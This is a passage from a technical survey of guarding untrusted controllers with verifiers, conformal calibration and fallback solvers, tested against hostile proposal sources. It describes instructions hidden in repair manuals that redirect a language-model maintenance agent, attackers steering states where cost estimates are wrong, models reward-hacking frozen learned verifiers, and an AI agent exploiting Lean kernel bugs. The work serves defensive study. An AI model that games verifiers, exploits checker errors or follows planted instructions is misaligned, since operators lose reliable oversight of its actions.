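Zhou and colleagues use a small neural network to estimate the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% quantiles of the cost-to-go in each state. The true cost-to-go should stay below the 90% quantile nine times out of ten. The acceptance rule uses the 50% quantile, the median. The spread, which is the distance between the 10% and 90% quantiles, indicates how uncertain the estimate is in that state.

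Training uses the pinball loss, which penalises errors in the two directions differently. If $y$ is the true value and $q$ the estimate of the quantile at level $\gamma$, the loss is

$$L_\gamma(q,y) = \begin{cases} \gamma\,(y-q) & \text{if } y > q,\\ (1-\gamma)\,(q-y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the 90% quantile, the training loss penalizes an estimate that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. Training therefore raises the estimate until only about a tenth of true values lie above it.

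The training objective also penalises a wide spread, because a larger estimation error loosens the cost bound. The evidence for this penalty is mixed, although Zhou and colleagues call it essential. In the battery tests, it lowered regret from 0.0531 to 0.0364 when averaged over ten training runs, but the results varied widely between runs. On CityLearn, a benchmark for controlling energy use in several buildings, regret was 0.0250 without the penalty and 0.0246 with it.

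### Conformal calibration

A network's own measure of its uncertainty can be badly wrong. Conformal calibration corrects it by comparing past estimates with true values. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) describe the standard procedure in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. It needs $n$ examples that played no part in training. Here each example is a state $s_i$ with its true cost-to-go $y_i$, which the solver supplies. The procedure gives each one a score, the size of the error relative to the spread $w(s_i)$ between the 10% and 90% quantiles:

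$$r_i = \frac{|\hat V_{0.5}(s_i) - y_i|}{w(s_i)}.$$

To cover a share $1-\delta$ of new states, sort the scores and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$, counting from the smallest. Call this score $\alpha$. The calibrated band is the median plus or minus

$$\varepsilon(s) = \alpha\,w(s).$$

The battery tests used 408 calibration states. For 90% coverage, $\alpha$ was 4.318, the 369th smallest score, and the band contained the true cost-to-go in 90.0% of 408 other states. For 80% coverage, $\alpha$ was 4.104. If the network's quantiles had been accurate and symmetric around the median, $\alpha$ would have been about 0.5, because the band would have needed only half the spread on either side. The network's spread was about eight times too narrow, perhaps partly because the training penalty favours a narrow spread.

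The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new one are equally likely to appear in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among all $n+1$ scores. The chance that it is no larger than the score in position $k$ is therefore at least $k/(n+1)$, and the formula for $k$ makes this at least $1-\delta$. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate, but the band is then wide.

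With the calibrated band, the cost check can assume the worst at both ends of a prefix:

$$g_k + \hat V_{0.5}(s_{t+k}) + \varepsilon(s_{t+k}) \le \hat V_{0.5}(s_t) - \varepsilon(s_t) + \tau\,|\hat V_{0.5}(s_t)|.$$

If the true values lie within both bands, the segment's real excess cannot be more than the allowance $\tau\,|\hat V_{0.5}(s_t)|$. But the stricter rule also rejects good proposals. In hour three of the battery example, the solver's own action has no excess cost and the allowance is 0.064, so the check rejects that action if $\varepsilon$ is more than 0.032 at each end.

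Covering 90% of individual states gives weak protection over a whole day, because one bad estimate may be enough to let an expensive segment through. A 24-hour day has up to 25 states at which segments can begin or end. To be 90% sure that the band holds at all of them, Zhou and colleagues divide the permitted 10% failure rate by 25, so each state needs 99.6% coverage. With 408 calibration scores, $\alpha$ is then the largest score, so a single unusual state sets the width of every band. For 95% confidence, the formula requires the 409th score, which does not exist, so the band becomes infinitely wide. Zhou and colleagues report calibration results for 80% and 90% coverage of single states, and at those levels the calculation gives no guarantee for a full day.

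Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) had the same difficulty in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*. Their system decides when advice from a language model is worth its price. The error band their theorem applies to was so wide that the system never requested advice. A narrower band, to which the theorem does not apply, gave useful results, but its coverage was only 47% in the states where the decision mattered. Calibrating separately for different groups of states raised this to 85%, still short of the 90% target.

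### Results on ordinary proposals

The cost check worked well in the battery tests when no proposals were hostile. Zhou and colleagues used a simple forecast-based source on 100 simulated days, with $\tau = 0.04$. The table gives the average regret, the regret that only 5% of days exceeded, and the share of solver calls that the system avoided.

| Check | Average regret | Regret exceeded on 5% of days | Solver calls avoided |
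|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility only | 0.4450 | 0.5817 | 100% |
| With the cost check | 0.0063 | 0.0953 | 60.4% |
| With the calibrated band | 0.0002 | 0.0465 | 37.2% |

The proposals were feasible in all three cases, so the cost check accounts for the whole improvement from 44.5% excess cost to less than 1%. The benefit of the calibrated band is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for its average runs from −0.005 to 0.006, and on another set of 100 days the interval for the ordinary cost check also included zero. The band helped more clearly on bad days, when it halved the regret. But the solver ran more often with the band, so the speed-up over running it at every step fell from 1.63 to 1.18 times.

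On that second set of days, Zhou and colleagues compared the network with two tables of costs-to-go. Regret was 0.0048 for the network, 0.0153 for a table based on forecasts, and 0.0261 for a table based on earlier solver runs. All three avoided 61% to 65% of solver calls. Even a fairly crude estimate therefore removed most of the excess cost.

The tolerance matters more than its small values suggest. These are medians over ten trained networks.

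| Tolerance $\tau$ | Battery: regret | Battery: solver calls avoided | CityLearn: regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0044 | 46.1% | 0.0239 |
| 0.04 | 0.0060 | 60.0% | 0.0242 |
| 0.12 | 0.0315 | 68.8% | 0.0252 |
| 0.20 | 0.2065 | 83.0% | 0.0265 |

Raising the tolerance from 0.12 to 0.20 increased regret more than sixfold in the battery tests but hardly changed it on CityLearn. An operator therefore cannot reuse a tolerance on another system without testing it there.

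The check also matters less when the proposals are good. A network trained to imitate the solver had a regret of only 0.0227 when whole plans were executed without a cost check. The check reduced this to 0.0081 at a tolerance of 0.04. At a tolerance of 0.40, the regret was 0.0304, slightly worse than without the check.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the cost bound with the measured excess. On 30 battery days, the tolerance term alone covered about 93% of accepted segments. With the calibrated band and its error term, the bound covered all of them, but it was on average more than 13 times the measured excess. Such a loose bound is more useful for ruling out very large excess costs than for predicting the actual cost.

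### When an attacker chooses the states

Zhou and colleagues took their calibration states from runs in which the solver chose the actions. During operation, the proposals affect which states the system reaches. Those states may differ from the calibration states even when the source of the proposals is honest, and an attacker can make them differ.

The battery example shows how this can make a perfect calibration result misleading. With correct planning, the battery never holds more than 4 kWh at the start of hour four, because it can discharge only 4 kWh in that hour and any extra energy would be wasted. Up to that level, each stored kWh lowers the remaining bill by 0.40. Suppose the network extends this pattern to fuller batteries. It correctly estimates a cost-to-go of 0.80 with 4 kWh, but estimates zero with 6 kWh, although the true figure is still 0.80.

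Calibration on the solver's runs would find no error, since those runs never reach 6 kWh at that hour. An attacker can propose discharging only 2 kWh in hour three, which costs 1.60 and leaves 6 kWh in the battery. The cost check accepts this because the estimated total is 1.60, below the limit of 1.664. The solver takes over in hour four, at a cost of 0.80. The day costs 3.20 instead of 2.40, a regret of one third, even though every action was feasible.

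The calibrated band would prevent this only if the network's spread happened to be wide for a battery holding 6 kWh, and the calibration data doesn't ensure that. The cost guarantee is therefore weaker than the guarantee against violations, which holds for any proposal because it doesn't depend on an estimate.

An attacker may succeed without leaving the range of the calibration data, because the coverage is an average over cases. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. A band that is always right for A and always wrong for B has 90% coverage, but an attacker who can choose the cases would choose only cases from B. Angelopoulos and Bates add that no method can guarantee the same coverage for every case without further assumptions.

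Selection has a similar effect. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that choosing the boldest policy that still looks safe favours policies whose risk has been underestimated. A source that can compare thousands of plans would likewise tend to find those whose final states have underestimated costs. The cost check also selects the longest prefix that passes, which may slightly favour low estimates even when the source is honest.

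Conformal methods are often described as "distribution-free", but *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) warns against confusing this with robustness to changes in the data. The term means only that the data may follow any distribution, as long as the new cases are exchangeable with the old ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, show how much coverage can suffer otherwise. On Australian electricity data, which drifted over time, bands with a 90% target fell far short of it for a long stretch. They also prove that the loss of coverage is at most

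$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z, Z^i).$$

$Z$ is the full data sequence, $Z^i$ is the same sequence with the new case and the $i$-th calibration case swapped, and $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ measures how easily one could tell the two apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). When the data drift slowly, the distances for recent cases may be small, and Barber and colleagues restore most of the coverage by giving those cases more weight. But an attacker can steer the system to states unlike any in the calibration data. Every distance may then be close to 1, and the bound guarantees almost no coverage. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) likewise concludes that, in network intrusion detection, an attack that raises the error scores enough can reduce coverage to zero.

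An ordinary change in conditions did not have this effect in the battery tests. On 18 days from a different season, plans from a learned source cost on average 13.7% less than the solver's, although $\tau$ was 0.12. The solver, which replanned every hour, did worse than the multi-hour plans on 15 of those days. But an attacker, unlike a change of season, would search for the network's mistakes.

Several methods can restore some of the guarantee if the operator can limit what the attacker does. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, add attacks to the calibration data of image classifiers. Coverage then stays near its target, for instance between 87% and 93%, over a range of attack strengths. Calibrating on stronger attacks shifts this range of strengths upwards without widening it, so the operator has to guess roughly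 how strong the real attack will be.

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) widen the band instead. They consider a car whose new driving plan changes how pedestrians behave, so data collected under the old plan no longer apply. They calculate how far a pedestrian's path could shift for a given change in the plan and add that distance to the safety margin. For the battery, one stored kWh changes the true cost-to-go by at most 0.40. Even if the network's estimate changed no faster, its error could grow by up to 0.80 for each kWh of distance from the calibration states. A band that wide would reject almost every proposal, because the allowance in the example never exceeds about 0.10.

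Prinster and colleagues limit how far a new policy can depart from a trusted one. Their method compares how likely each action is under the two policies and caps the ratio at a level that the trusted policy's data can support. This would keep the system close to states for which calibration data exist. However, the method requires knowing the new policy's probabilities, and an attacker has no reason to reveal them.

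## What hostile proposals achieved with and without the verifier

Experiments with hostile sources can check the proof's conclusion that the software blocks every violation. They matter more for cost, because the guarantee on cost depends on estimates.

### The two systems and their attackers

Zhou and colleagues tested hostile proposals on two simulated systems. The first is a battery that takes one action from a fixed list of charging and discharging levels every hour for 24 hours, while load, solar output and prices vary. The second is unit commitment over 48 steps, in which the source proposes which power plants to switch on or off.

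The four simplest attackers each follow a rule and ignore the checks. One always proposes infeasible actions, one always proposes charging, one acts against the forecast, and one proposes random actions. Two more capable attackers know the verifier, the cost estimates, the transition rule, the stage costs and the solver, and they search for a new plan at every decision. One looks for the most severe violation, and the other looks for the most expensive prefix that the system will accept. The last attacker is a network trained against the frozen checks to propose feasible, high-cost plans. All of the attackers can propose anything, but none can change the trusted parts.

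The simulation executed the proposals directly in the unguarded condition. The guarded condition used the verifier, the cost check and the fallback solver together, so only the fall in violations can be attributed to the verifier.

### Searching for violations

The violation-seeking search had the same result on both systems.

| System | Runs | Runs with a violation, unguarded | Runs with a violation, guarded | Solver calls avoided, guarded |
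|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Unit commitment | 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The verifier rejected every proposal and the solver chose every action, so the attack removed all the benefit of the proposal source. With ordinary proposals, the guarded system completed unit-commitment runs 1.79 to 2.96 times as fast as the solver alone. Under attack, an operator has to wait for the solver at all 48 steps, or about 22 minutes at 27.8 seconds per decision. An operator who relies on the faster speed could miss a deadline.

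*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) treats this kind of delay as an attacker's goal in itself. Its system protects a language model that orders machine maintenance, and passes suspicious cases to a human planner. An attacker who cannot change a decision may still be able to stop the model from doing useful work by forcing such a handover.

The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look. The verifier and the simulation used the same transition rule in these tests, so a correctly written verifier could not have let a violation through. Without the proof, 50 runs with no violation would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%.

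This attack also did not test the assumption that a feasible action always exists. Because the verifier rejected every proposal, the system visited only states that the solver had chosen, and the attacker could not steer it into a dead end such as the empty battery in the four-hour example. The cost-seeking attackers did move the systems away from the solver's path without causing a violation, which somewhat supports the assumption, but none of them searched for a dead end.

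*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) compares a physical check with simpler ones on a simulated power grid with 14 connection points and 20 lines. In each trial, a source proposed one command, such as disconnecting a line, changing a generator's output or cutting off some customers. In 500 trials with an attack, the source proposed 421 unsafe commands, and Rafy ran the same commands through four kinds of check.

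| Check before execution | Unsafe commands executed |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Correct format and number ranges | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious wording | 210 |
| Simulation of the grid after the command | 0 |

The format check stopped nothing because every unsafe command was correctly formatted. The wording filter recognised only two of the four styles of malicious instruction. The simulation calculated whether each command would overload a line or cut off part of the grid, regardless of wording. It also stopped 40 unsafe commands in 500 trials without an attack, and it blocked no safe ones.

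Rafy presents the zero only as proof that the program follows its own rules, because the same model of the grid decided which commands counted as unsafe and which ones to block. The commands came from a random generator that he had set to choose unsafe ones 84% of the time, so the 421 does not measure how easily anyone can trick a language model.

Violations can also be low because the system has stopped working. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) describes a rule layer for robot arms that replaced commands near a forbidden zone with zero movement. Under deliberate attack, the layer removed 98.2% to 100% of violations on five one-arm tasks, mostly because the robot barely moved. On a two-arm task, it removed only 34.9%, because it checked only the first arm's position.

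The fallback solver avoids the problem of the motionless robot. When a source proposed only infeasible battery actions, the guarded regret was −0.0001, so the battery performed about as well as with the solver alone.

### Raising the cost of the battery

The next table gives results for the battery attackers whose cost Zhou and colleagues report. None caused a violation in the guarded condition.

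| Proposal source | Days | Days with a violation, unguarded | Regret, unguarded | Regret, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always infeasible | 30 | 100% | 246.9 | −0.0001 |
| Always charge | 30 | 100% | 247.9 | 0.119 |
| Against the forecast | 30 | 100% | 247.1 | 0.042 |
| Random | 30 | 100% | 189.7 | 0.114 |
| Trained network | 100 | 0% | 0.570 | 0.014 |

A regret of 247 would mean a bill 248 times the solver's. No feasible source came close to this, so the figure probably consists almost entirely of penalties that the simulation charges for violations. The unguarded figures for the four rules therefore cannot be compared with the network's 0.570, which is a real excess cost of 57%.

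That was the highest regret of any feasible source, but honest sources came close. Without the checks, a simple forecast-based source had a regret of 0.439, and a controller built with reinforcement learning had 0.503. Most of the damage that the network did without the checks could therefore have happened by mistake.

The verifier alone would not have helped against the network, because the network's plans were feasible. The cost check reduced the regret from 0.570 to 0.014, and on 95% of days it was no higher than 0.022. Coverage, which in the other tests is the share of accepted segments whose excess cost stayed within the bound, was 99%. The system again lost speed, avoiding 33% of solver calls, compared with 60.4% for the forecast-based source in the main battery tests.

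### Why 0.014 is not the worst case

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a learned attacker "fares no better" than their other attackers. This is true for violations, but the cost results give a reason to doubt the learned attacker as a test of the verifier. A rule that always charges left a guarded regret of 0.119, more than eight times the learned attacker's, and random proposals left 0.114, though neither uses any information about the checks.

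The rules ran for 30 days and the network for 100, and their tolerances may also have differed. Zhou and colleagues state a tolerance of 0.08 for the language models tested alongside the rules, but it is unclear whether the rules had the same one. The main battery tests used 0.04. For the forecast-based source, raising the tolerance from 0.04 to 0.08 roughly doubled the median regret, from 0.0060 to 0.0129. A similar effect on the rules would explain only part of the gap.

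It seems more likely that the network was good at writing expensive plans but poor at getting them accepted. The check rejected its more aggressive proposals, and most of the plans used came from the solver. On its bad days, the network caused even less regret than the honest forecast, whose regret exceeded 0.0953 on 5% of days in the main tests. One honest language model, Gemma-4-E2B, had a guarded regret of 0.094. An attacker that does less harm than an honest model has probably not found the worst plan. Guo and colleagues saw a similar problem in attacks on Atari controllers, where better attack settings doubled the measured damage.

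The four-hour example shows what a better attacker would do. Suppose the tolerance is 0.04 and all cost estimates are exact. The source submits the following plan, then resubmits the remaining part each hour.

| Hour | Proposed action | Cost | Excess over the best continuation | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | charge 0.68 | 0.268 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| 2 | charge 2.71 | 0.471 | 0.087 | 0.089 |
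| 3 | discharge 3.21 | 1.116 | 0.072 | 0.074 |
| 4 | discharge 3.92 | 0.832 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Total | | 2.687 | 0.287 | |

In hour one, the house charges too little and can no longer fill the battery before the expensive hours. This wastes 0.096, exactly the allowance. Any longer prefix would waste more, so the system accepts only the first action and then grants a new allowance for hour two. By the end of the day, the bill is 12% above the best plan's, three times the tolerance. The solver never runs, so an operator who tracked solver calls would think the source was doing very well.

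This attack needs finely adjustable actions. If the battery could charge and discharge only in whole kWh, the smallest wasteful step would cost 0.30, more than any hour's allowance, and the attacker would gain nothing. The battery of Zhou and colleagues has a fixed list of actions, which may have protected it in the same way, but the list did not stop the charging rule from causing a regret of 0.119. Broda-Milian and colleagues found that fixed actions also reduced the effect of falsified readings.

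For a battery of this kind, it should be possible to calculate the worst case instead of searching for it. Let $W(s)$ be the highest cost that an attacker can still cause from state $s$ when the checks are running. The attacker has two options. It can propose something infeasible, so that the solver acts, or it can get any acceptable prefix executed by adding an infeasible action after it. Therefore

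$$W(s) = \max\Big\{\,c(s,a_F) + W(s_F),\;\; \max_{p}\,\big[g(p) + W(s_p)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $a_F$ is the solver's action, $s_F$ is the state after it, $g(p)$ is the cost of prefix $p$, and $s_p$ is the state after that prefix. The inner maximum covers every prefix that passes both checks. Since $W$ is zero at the end of the day, a program can compute it backwards from the last hour. With a fixed list of actions and a recorded day of prices and loads, the number of states is finite and may be small enough for an exact answer. Removing the solver option and allowing every feasible prefix would give the worst unguarded day. Without these worst-case figures, 0.570 and 0.014 show only what this particular network achieved.

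### The cost attack on unit commitment

On unit commitment, the cost-seeking search came in two versions, with very different results. With the bounded version, which had to keep its proposals within local cost limits, guarded regret was 0.014 and the system avoided 98% of solver calls. In the same test, an honest rule that keeps the current plants running had a regret of 0.026, and the system avoided 93% of calls. The bounded attack therefore led to lower costs and faster runs than the honest rule, although it was meant to do worse. Every accepted segment stayed within the cost bound.

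This is weak evidence that the bound withstands attack, because the restriction had already removed the most harmful proposals. On the battery, the bounded search was no more harmful than the ordinary forecast. The comparison with the honest rule also applies only to this test. In the main unit-commitment runs, the same rule had a regret of 0.015 and avoided 63.6% of solver calls.

The unbounded version could search for the highest-cost proposals that the system would accept. It caused no violation, but coverage fell to 0. If coverage means the same here as in the other tests, no accepted segment stayed within its nominal cost allowance.

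If the estimates had been exact, the check would have rejected every such segment. The attacker most likely found states where the estimated cost-to-go was too low, as in the example of the battery that holds 6 kWh in the last hour. The regret bound allows for such errors, but it is useful only if someone knows how large they can be, and in this test the attacker was selecting the states where they were large.

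Zhou and colleagues give no regret for the unbounded attack, so we can't tell whether the segments exceeded their allowance by a little or a lot. Pramita and O'Sullivan showed that permitted schedules can be expensive, but their controllers ran on a different set of plants. The trained network might have given another estimate, but Zhou and colleagues report its results only for the battery.

A daily spending limit would make this attack harder to repeat, because money already spent would count at its true amount, even if the check had underestimated it beforehand.

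### A portfolio agent under attack

In trading, permitted actions can also be unwise. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, built an agent that divides money among ten assets in a simulated market. Once a month, an untrusted controller chooses settings such as how much risk to accept, and a solver then picks the portfolio. The trusted part of the system sets trading limits that the controller cannot change. No asset may exceed 25% of the portfolio, and changes in the assets' portfolio shares may total at most 20 percentage points a month.

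Alzahrani attacked the agent in four ways and compared it with a simple rule that chooses portfolios without a solver. The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by its volatility, so a higher value is better. The drawdown is the largest fall from a peak.

| Condition | Sharpe ratio | Largest drawdown | Infeasible trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.56 | 10.5% | 0 |
| Random controller settings | 0.50 | 12.4% | 0 |
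| False information about the market's state | 0.52 | 10.4% | 0 |
| Quality check bypassed | 0.55 | 9.9% | 0 |
| Controller that maximises trading | 0.83 | 16.7% | 0 |
| Simple rule, no solver | 0.50 | 25.7% | 345 |
| Simple rule, moved to the nearest permitted portfolio | 0.72 | 19.4% | 0 |

The simple rule broke a limit in all 345 of its monthly decisions (69 in each of five runs). Moving each of its portfolios to a permitted one removed every violation, so with this correction the more elaborate agent is no better at staying within the limits.

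Under the hostile controller, the agent's Sharpe ratio rose from 0.56 to 0.83, an apparent improvement, but its largest drawdown also rose, from 10.5% to 16.7%. Holding equal amounts of all ten assets gave similar results, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.74 and a drawdown of 18.5%. Alzahrani concludes that the attack moved the agent along the usual trade-off between returns and losses. Although every trade was permitted, an investor who had asked for low risk would have received a different portfolio from the one intended.

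Alzahrani preregistered the hypothesis that the design would contain a corrupted controller, but the results did not support it. The attacked agent had a higher Sharpe ratio than the corrected simple rule (0.83 against 0.72), but the two took different amounts of risk, so the difference did not show that the agent's decisions were better protected.

The attack was also rather mild. The agent normally changed its portfolio by 18.1 points a month, so a controller that increased trading could add less than 2 points before reaching the 20-point cap. At a trading cost of 0.08%, the full 20 points cost only 0.016% of the portfolio. A controller trained to lose money would be a harder test. The differences in the Sharpe ratio could also be due to chance, because each condition had only five runs and most had standard deviations of about 0.3 to 0.4.

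The zeros in the last column come from checks that Alzahrani made after each decision, whereas the system of Zhou and colleagues checks beforehand. Alzahrani's program slightly adjusted the solver's portfolio before trading, and the design did not guarantee that the adjusted portfolio would still be feasible.

The agent also had a check on the quality of its market forecasts. When an attack bypassed this check, the Sharpe ratio hardly changed and the drawdown was the lowest in the table. Good results over a few runs therefore did not show whether the check was working, just as feasible trades did not show whether the decisions were sound.

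Arunkumar and colleagues demonstrate a similar gap in their maintenance system by attacking it. The language model reads sensor data and repair manuals, then issues a work order. A trusted program uses the sensor data to estimate how long the machine will last, works out how urgent the repair is, and rejects any order with a different urgency. When an attacker hid instructions in a manual, the urgency still changed at a rate of 0.29 despite a defensive prompt. The trusted program necessarily reduced this to 0.00, because it compares every order with its own answer. Against falsified sensor data, the rate fell from 0.54 to 0.12.

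But the program compares only the urgency. When Arunkumar and colleagues wrote hidden instructions that left the urgency correct but changed other parts of the work order, the program did not stop them.

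## Whether the protection depends on what the attacker knows

Zhou and colleagues let their best-informed attackers read the whole verifier, and those attackers still caused no violation. An operator might still want to keep the verifier secret. Secrecy is easy to confuse with integrity, which means that the attacker cannot change the verifier, and with soundness, which means that every action the verifier accepts is feasible.

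The four-hour battery example shows how the three differ. In hour one the house uses 2 kWh, so charging the battery with 3.4 kWh requires importing 5.4 kWh through a connection that delivers at most 5 kWh. Suppose an attacker proposes this action to three different verifiers.

| Verifier | What the attacker can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct limit of 5 kWh, published | Read everything, change nothing | Rejected |
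| Limit entered as 5.5 kWh by mistake, secret | Neither read nor change anything | Accepted |
| Correct limit of 5 kWh, secret | Overwrite the limit with 6 kWh | Accepted |

The published verifier rejects the action because 5.4 is more than 5, whatever the attacker knows. The verifier with the mistaken limit accepts the action even when someone proposes it by accident. The guarantee against violations therefore depends on soundness and integrity, not secrecy.

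Attacking the controller's value estimates causes no violation either, since the import check never uses them. Knowledge can still help an attacker raise the bill, because someone who can read the cost check's estimates can more easily find errors in them.

### Programming errors in an exact checker

A check that is exact in theory may still contain programming errors. Some of the clearest recent cases come from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Its trusted part, the kernel, is public, and someone submitting a proof cannot change it. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it although it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) traces the failure to a missing check in the program, not to a flaw in Lean's theory. The developers had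 a fix one hour after they received the report.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) lists three more errors that AI-driven testing found in a later version. An OpenAI agent used one of them to prove a contradiction in two separate ways.

Public code probably made these errors easier to find for both attackers and honest testers. Lean's developers responded with more openness. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes a command that rechecks a proof with several kernels, one of which comes with a machine-checked proof of its own consistency. That proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but errors could remain in the compiler and the other software that runs it. Breitner, who supervised the work on that kernel, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit such errors without being asked to.

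A battery verifier compares a few numbers with fixed limits, so it should be much easier to prove correct than a proof checker. The Lean cases are still a reason to prove it correct, because years of use with very few known errors did not show that Lean's kernel was sound.

### A search against three verifiers

Learned verifiers make a different kind of error because they only approximate the true standard, and no single correction removes all such errors. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, measured the effects of running a search against learned verifiers. The task was to find a short program that turns eight given inputs into the right outputs, and a program's true quality was the share of outputs it got right.

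The sound verifier ran each program. The learned verifier predicted quality from surface features, such as how often each operation occurred. A third verifier started out the same as the learned one, but Reddy and Karmakar periodically retrained it on real runs of programs that the search had visited. The table gives averages over 40 tasks.

| Verifier | True quality reached | Score minus true quality |
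|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.869 | 0 |
| Learned, frozen | 0.178 | +0.037 |
| Learned, corrected by real tests | 0.297 | −0.101 |

With the sound verifier, the search could raise its score only by finding better programs. With the frozen learned verifier, it soon settled on programs that the verifier overrated. The search used only the scores, so hiding the verifier's parameters would have made no difference.

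Correction helped, but it required 250 real program runs per search and left most of the gap to the sound verifier. Retraining can lower a verifier's scores for certain programs it overrates, but a verifier that relies on operation counts still does not test what a program does.

Reddy and Karmakar repeated the experiment on 100 tasks with about ten billion possible programs. The frozen verifier overrated the searches' programs by 0.26 to 0.28, and correction reduced this to 0.04 or less. One of the three searches was designed to anticipate the corrections by moving to untested programs. Even so, the corrected verifier overrated its programs by only 0.039, and their true quality was 0.279, compared with 0.206 under the frozen verifier. Knowing how the corrections worked therefore helped this attacker little, though an attacker trained against them might do better. In another search, correction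 did not improve true quality (0.207 against 0.211), apparently because the search got stuck after the first correction.

A system can run into a verifier's errors without anyone targeting them. In a further test, a language model wrote programs that were not meant to deceive, and then judged them without running them. Its choices reached 83.5% of the quality of the best available program when it chose between two, but only 72.9% when it chose among 32, because a larger pool contains more programs that look better than they are. A stronger judge's choices fell only from 85.5% to 82.1%, a drop that may be due to chance.

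Accuracy on ordinary proposals therefore poorly predicts how well a verifier will withstand a search for proposals that fool it. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 robot verifiers in *No Free Checker* and found that every accuracy figure they collected came from candidates not chosen to fool the verifier. They argue that average accuracy may be enough for ranking recorded runs, but a verifier that decides whether a robot may act must have no exploitable region.

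A test by Zhou and colleagues has the same limitation. They added random errors to the battery state that the verifier predicted, up to 20% of its range. The verifier never accepted an infeasible action, and the share of solver calls avoided fell from 63.5% to 44.5%. The results without added errors closely match those of the ordinary forecast-based source, whose proposals were feasible anyway. If the test used that source, the errors could only cause needless rejections, so the test doesn't show that a faulty verifier would still block infeasible actions. An attacker would propose actions just beyond the limit, where a random error might let one through.

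### What freezing protects and what it preserves

Freezing the verifier stops the proposal source from shifting the verifier's standard. Suppose a battery verifier learned its import limit from experience and accepted any import up to 2% above the highest so far. A source that always proposed the largest acceptable import could raise the limit from 5 kWh to about 6.1 kWh in ten steps, whereas a fixed limit would stay at 5 kWh.

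A mistaken limit would stay in place too. If an engineer has entered 5.5 kWh by mistake, an attacker who discovers the error can exploit it every hour until someone corrects it. The harm grows when a controller learns from the verifier's scores, because training makes the exploit more frequent.

Reddy and Karmakar show this with a small language model that learned to write Python programs. They trained it four times, for 400 steps each, with different sources of reward. They again measured true quality by running the programs.

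| Source of reward | Reward at the end | True quality at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Learned verifier, frozen | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Learned verifier, retrained on another model's judgements | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Learned verifier, retrained on real tests | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Real tests of every program | 0.460 | 0.460 |

Training against the frozen verifier produced the highest reward and the worst programs. True quality had risen to 0.617 earlier in that run, so the verifier was useful until the model began to exploit its errors. Retraining the verifier on real tests of 10% of the programs prevented most of the collapse. These figures come from one run per method, but *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also reports that a fixed, imperfect verifier's scores rose while correctness fell, and that corrections based on audits reversed the trend.

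Corrections based on the judging model's estimates helped less than those based on real tests, probably because the estimates were off by 0.321 on average. Reddy and Karmakar also warn that an agent could attack the tests, delay their results or submit only easy cases. A verifier should therefore be closed to the proposal source, but its engineers should be able to correct it between runs using measurements that the source cannot influence.

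The effect of an error frozen into the verifier depends on its direction. A battery limit entered as 4.8 kWh instead of 5 wastes some capacity, while a limit of 5.2 lets violations through. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry when they trained a language model to explain access-control decisions. Each decision depends on features of a request, such as the user's role, and a program can compute exactly which of them mattered. With this program as the verifier, explanation quality rose from 0.731 to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

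A more lenient verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. The score it gave reached 0.940, but true quality fell to 0.667 because the model learned to pad its explanations. One late example cited eight features when three were enough. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. The difference had the same direction in a second implementation, but its size remained uncertain.

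Training with an outdated verifier that lacked one rule did no measurable harm, and the runs ended at 0.875 and 0.840. That result does not carry over to a verifier that decides which actions to execute. Training depends mainly on whether better answers get higher scores, and a missing rule may barely change how answers rank. But if a verifier that controls execution lacks a prohibition, it may accept every action that only that rule would have stopped. In the same study, deleting the most influential rule changed the decision for 10.1% of the 124,416 possible requests.

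### Learned filters where no exact model exists

Engineers can write down a battery's limits, but they would struggle to specify when a four-legged robot will fall while an opponent runs at it. Exact methods for computing the safe states scale badly with the number of variables, and such a robot may have dozens. A learned verifier may therefore be the best one available.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, built a safety filter for a game in which two robots each try to reach the other's end of a field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Wu and colleagues first trained the filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. The filter contains a critic, which estimates whether an action is safe, and a fallback policy, which tries to keep the robot out of danger. If the critic rates a proposed action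 unsafe, the filter looks for a similar action that the critic accepts, and uses the fallback policy if it finds none.

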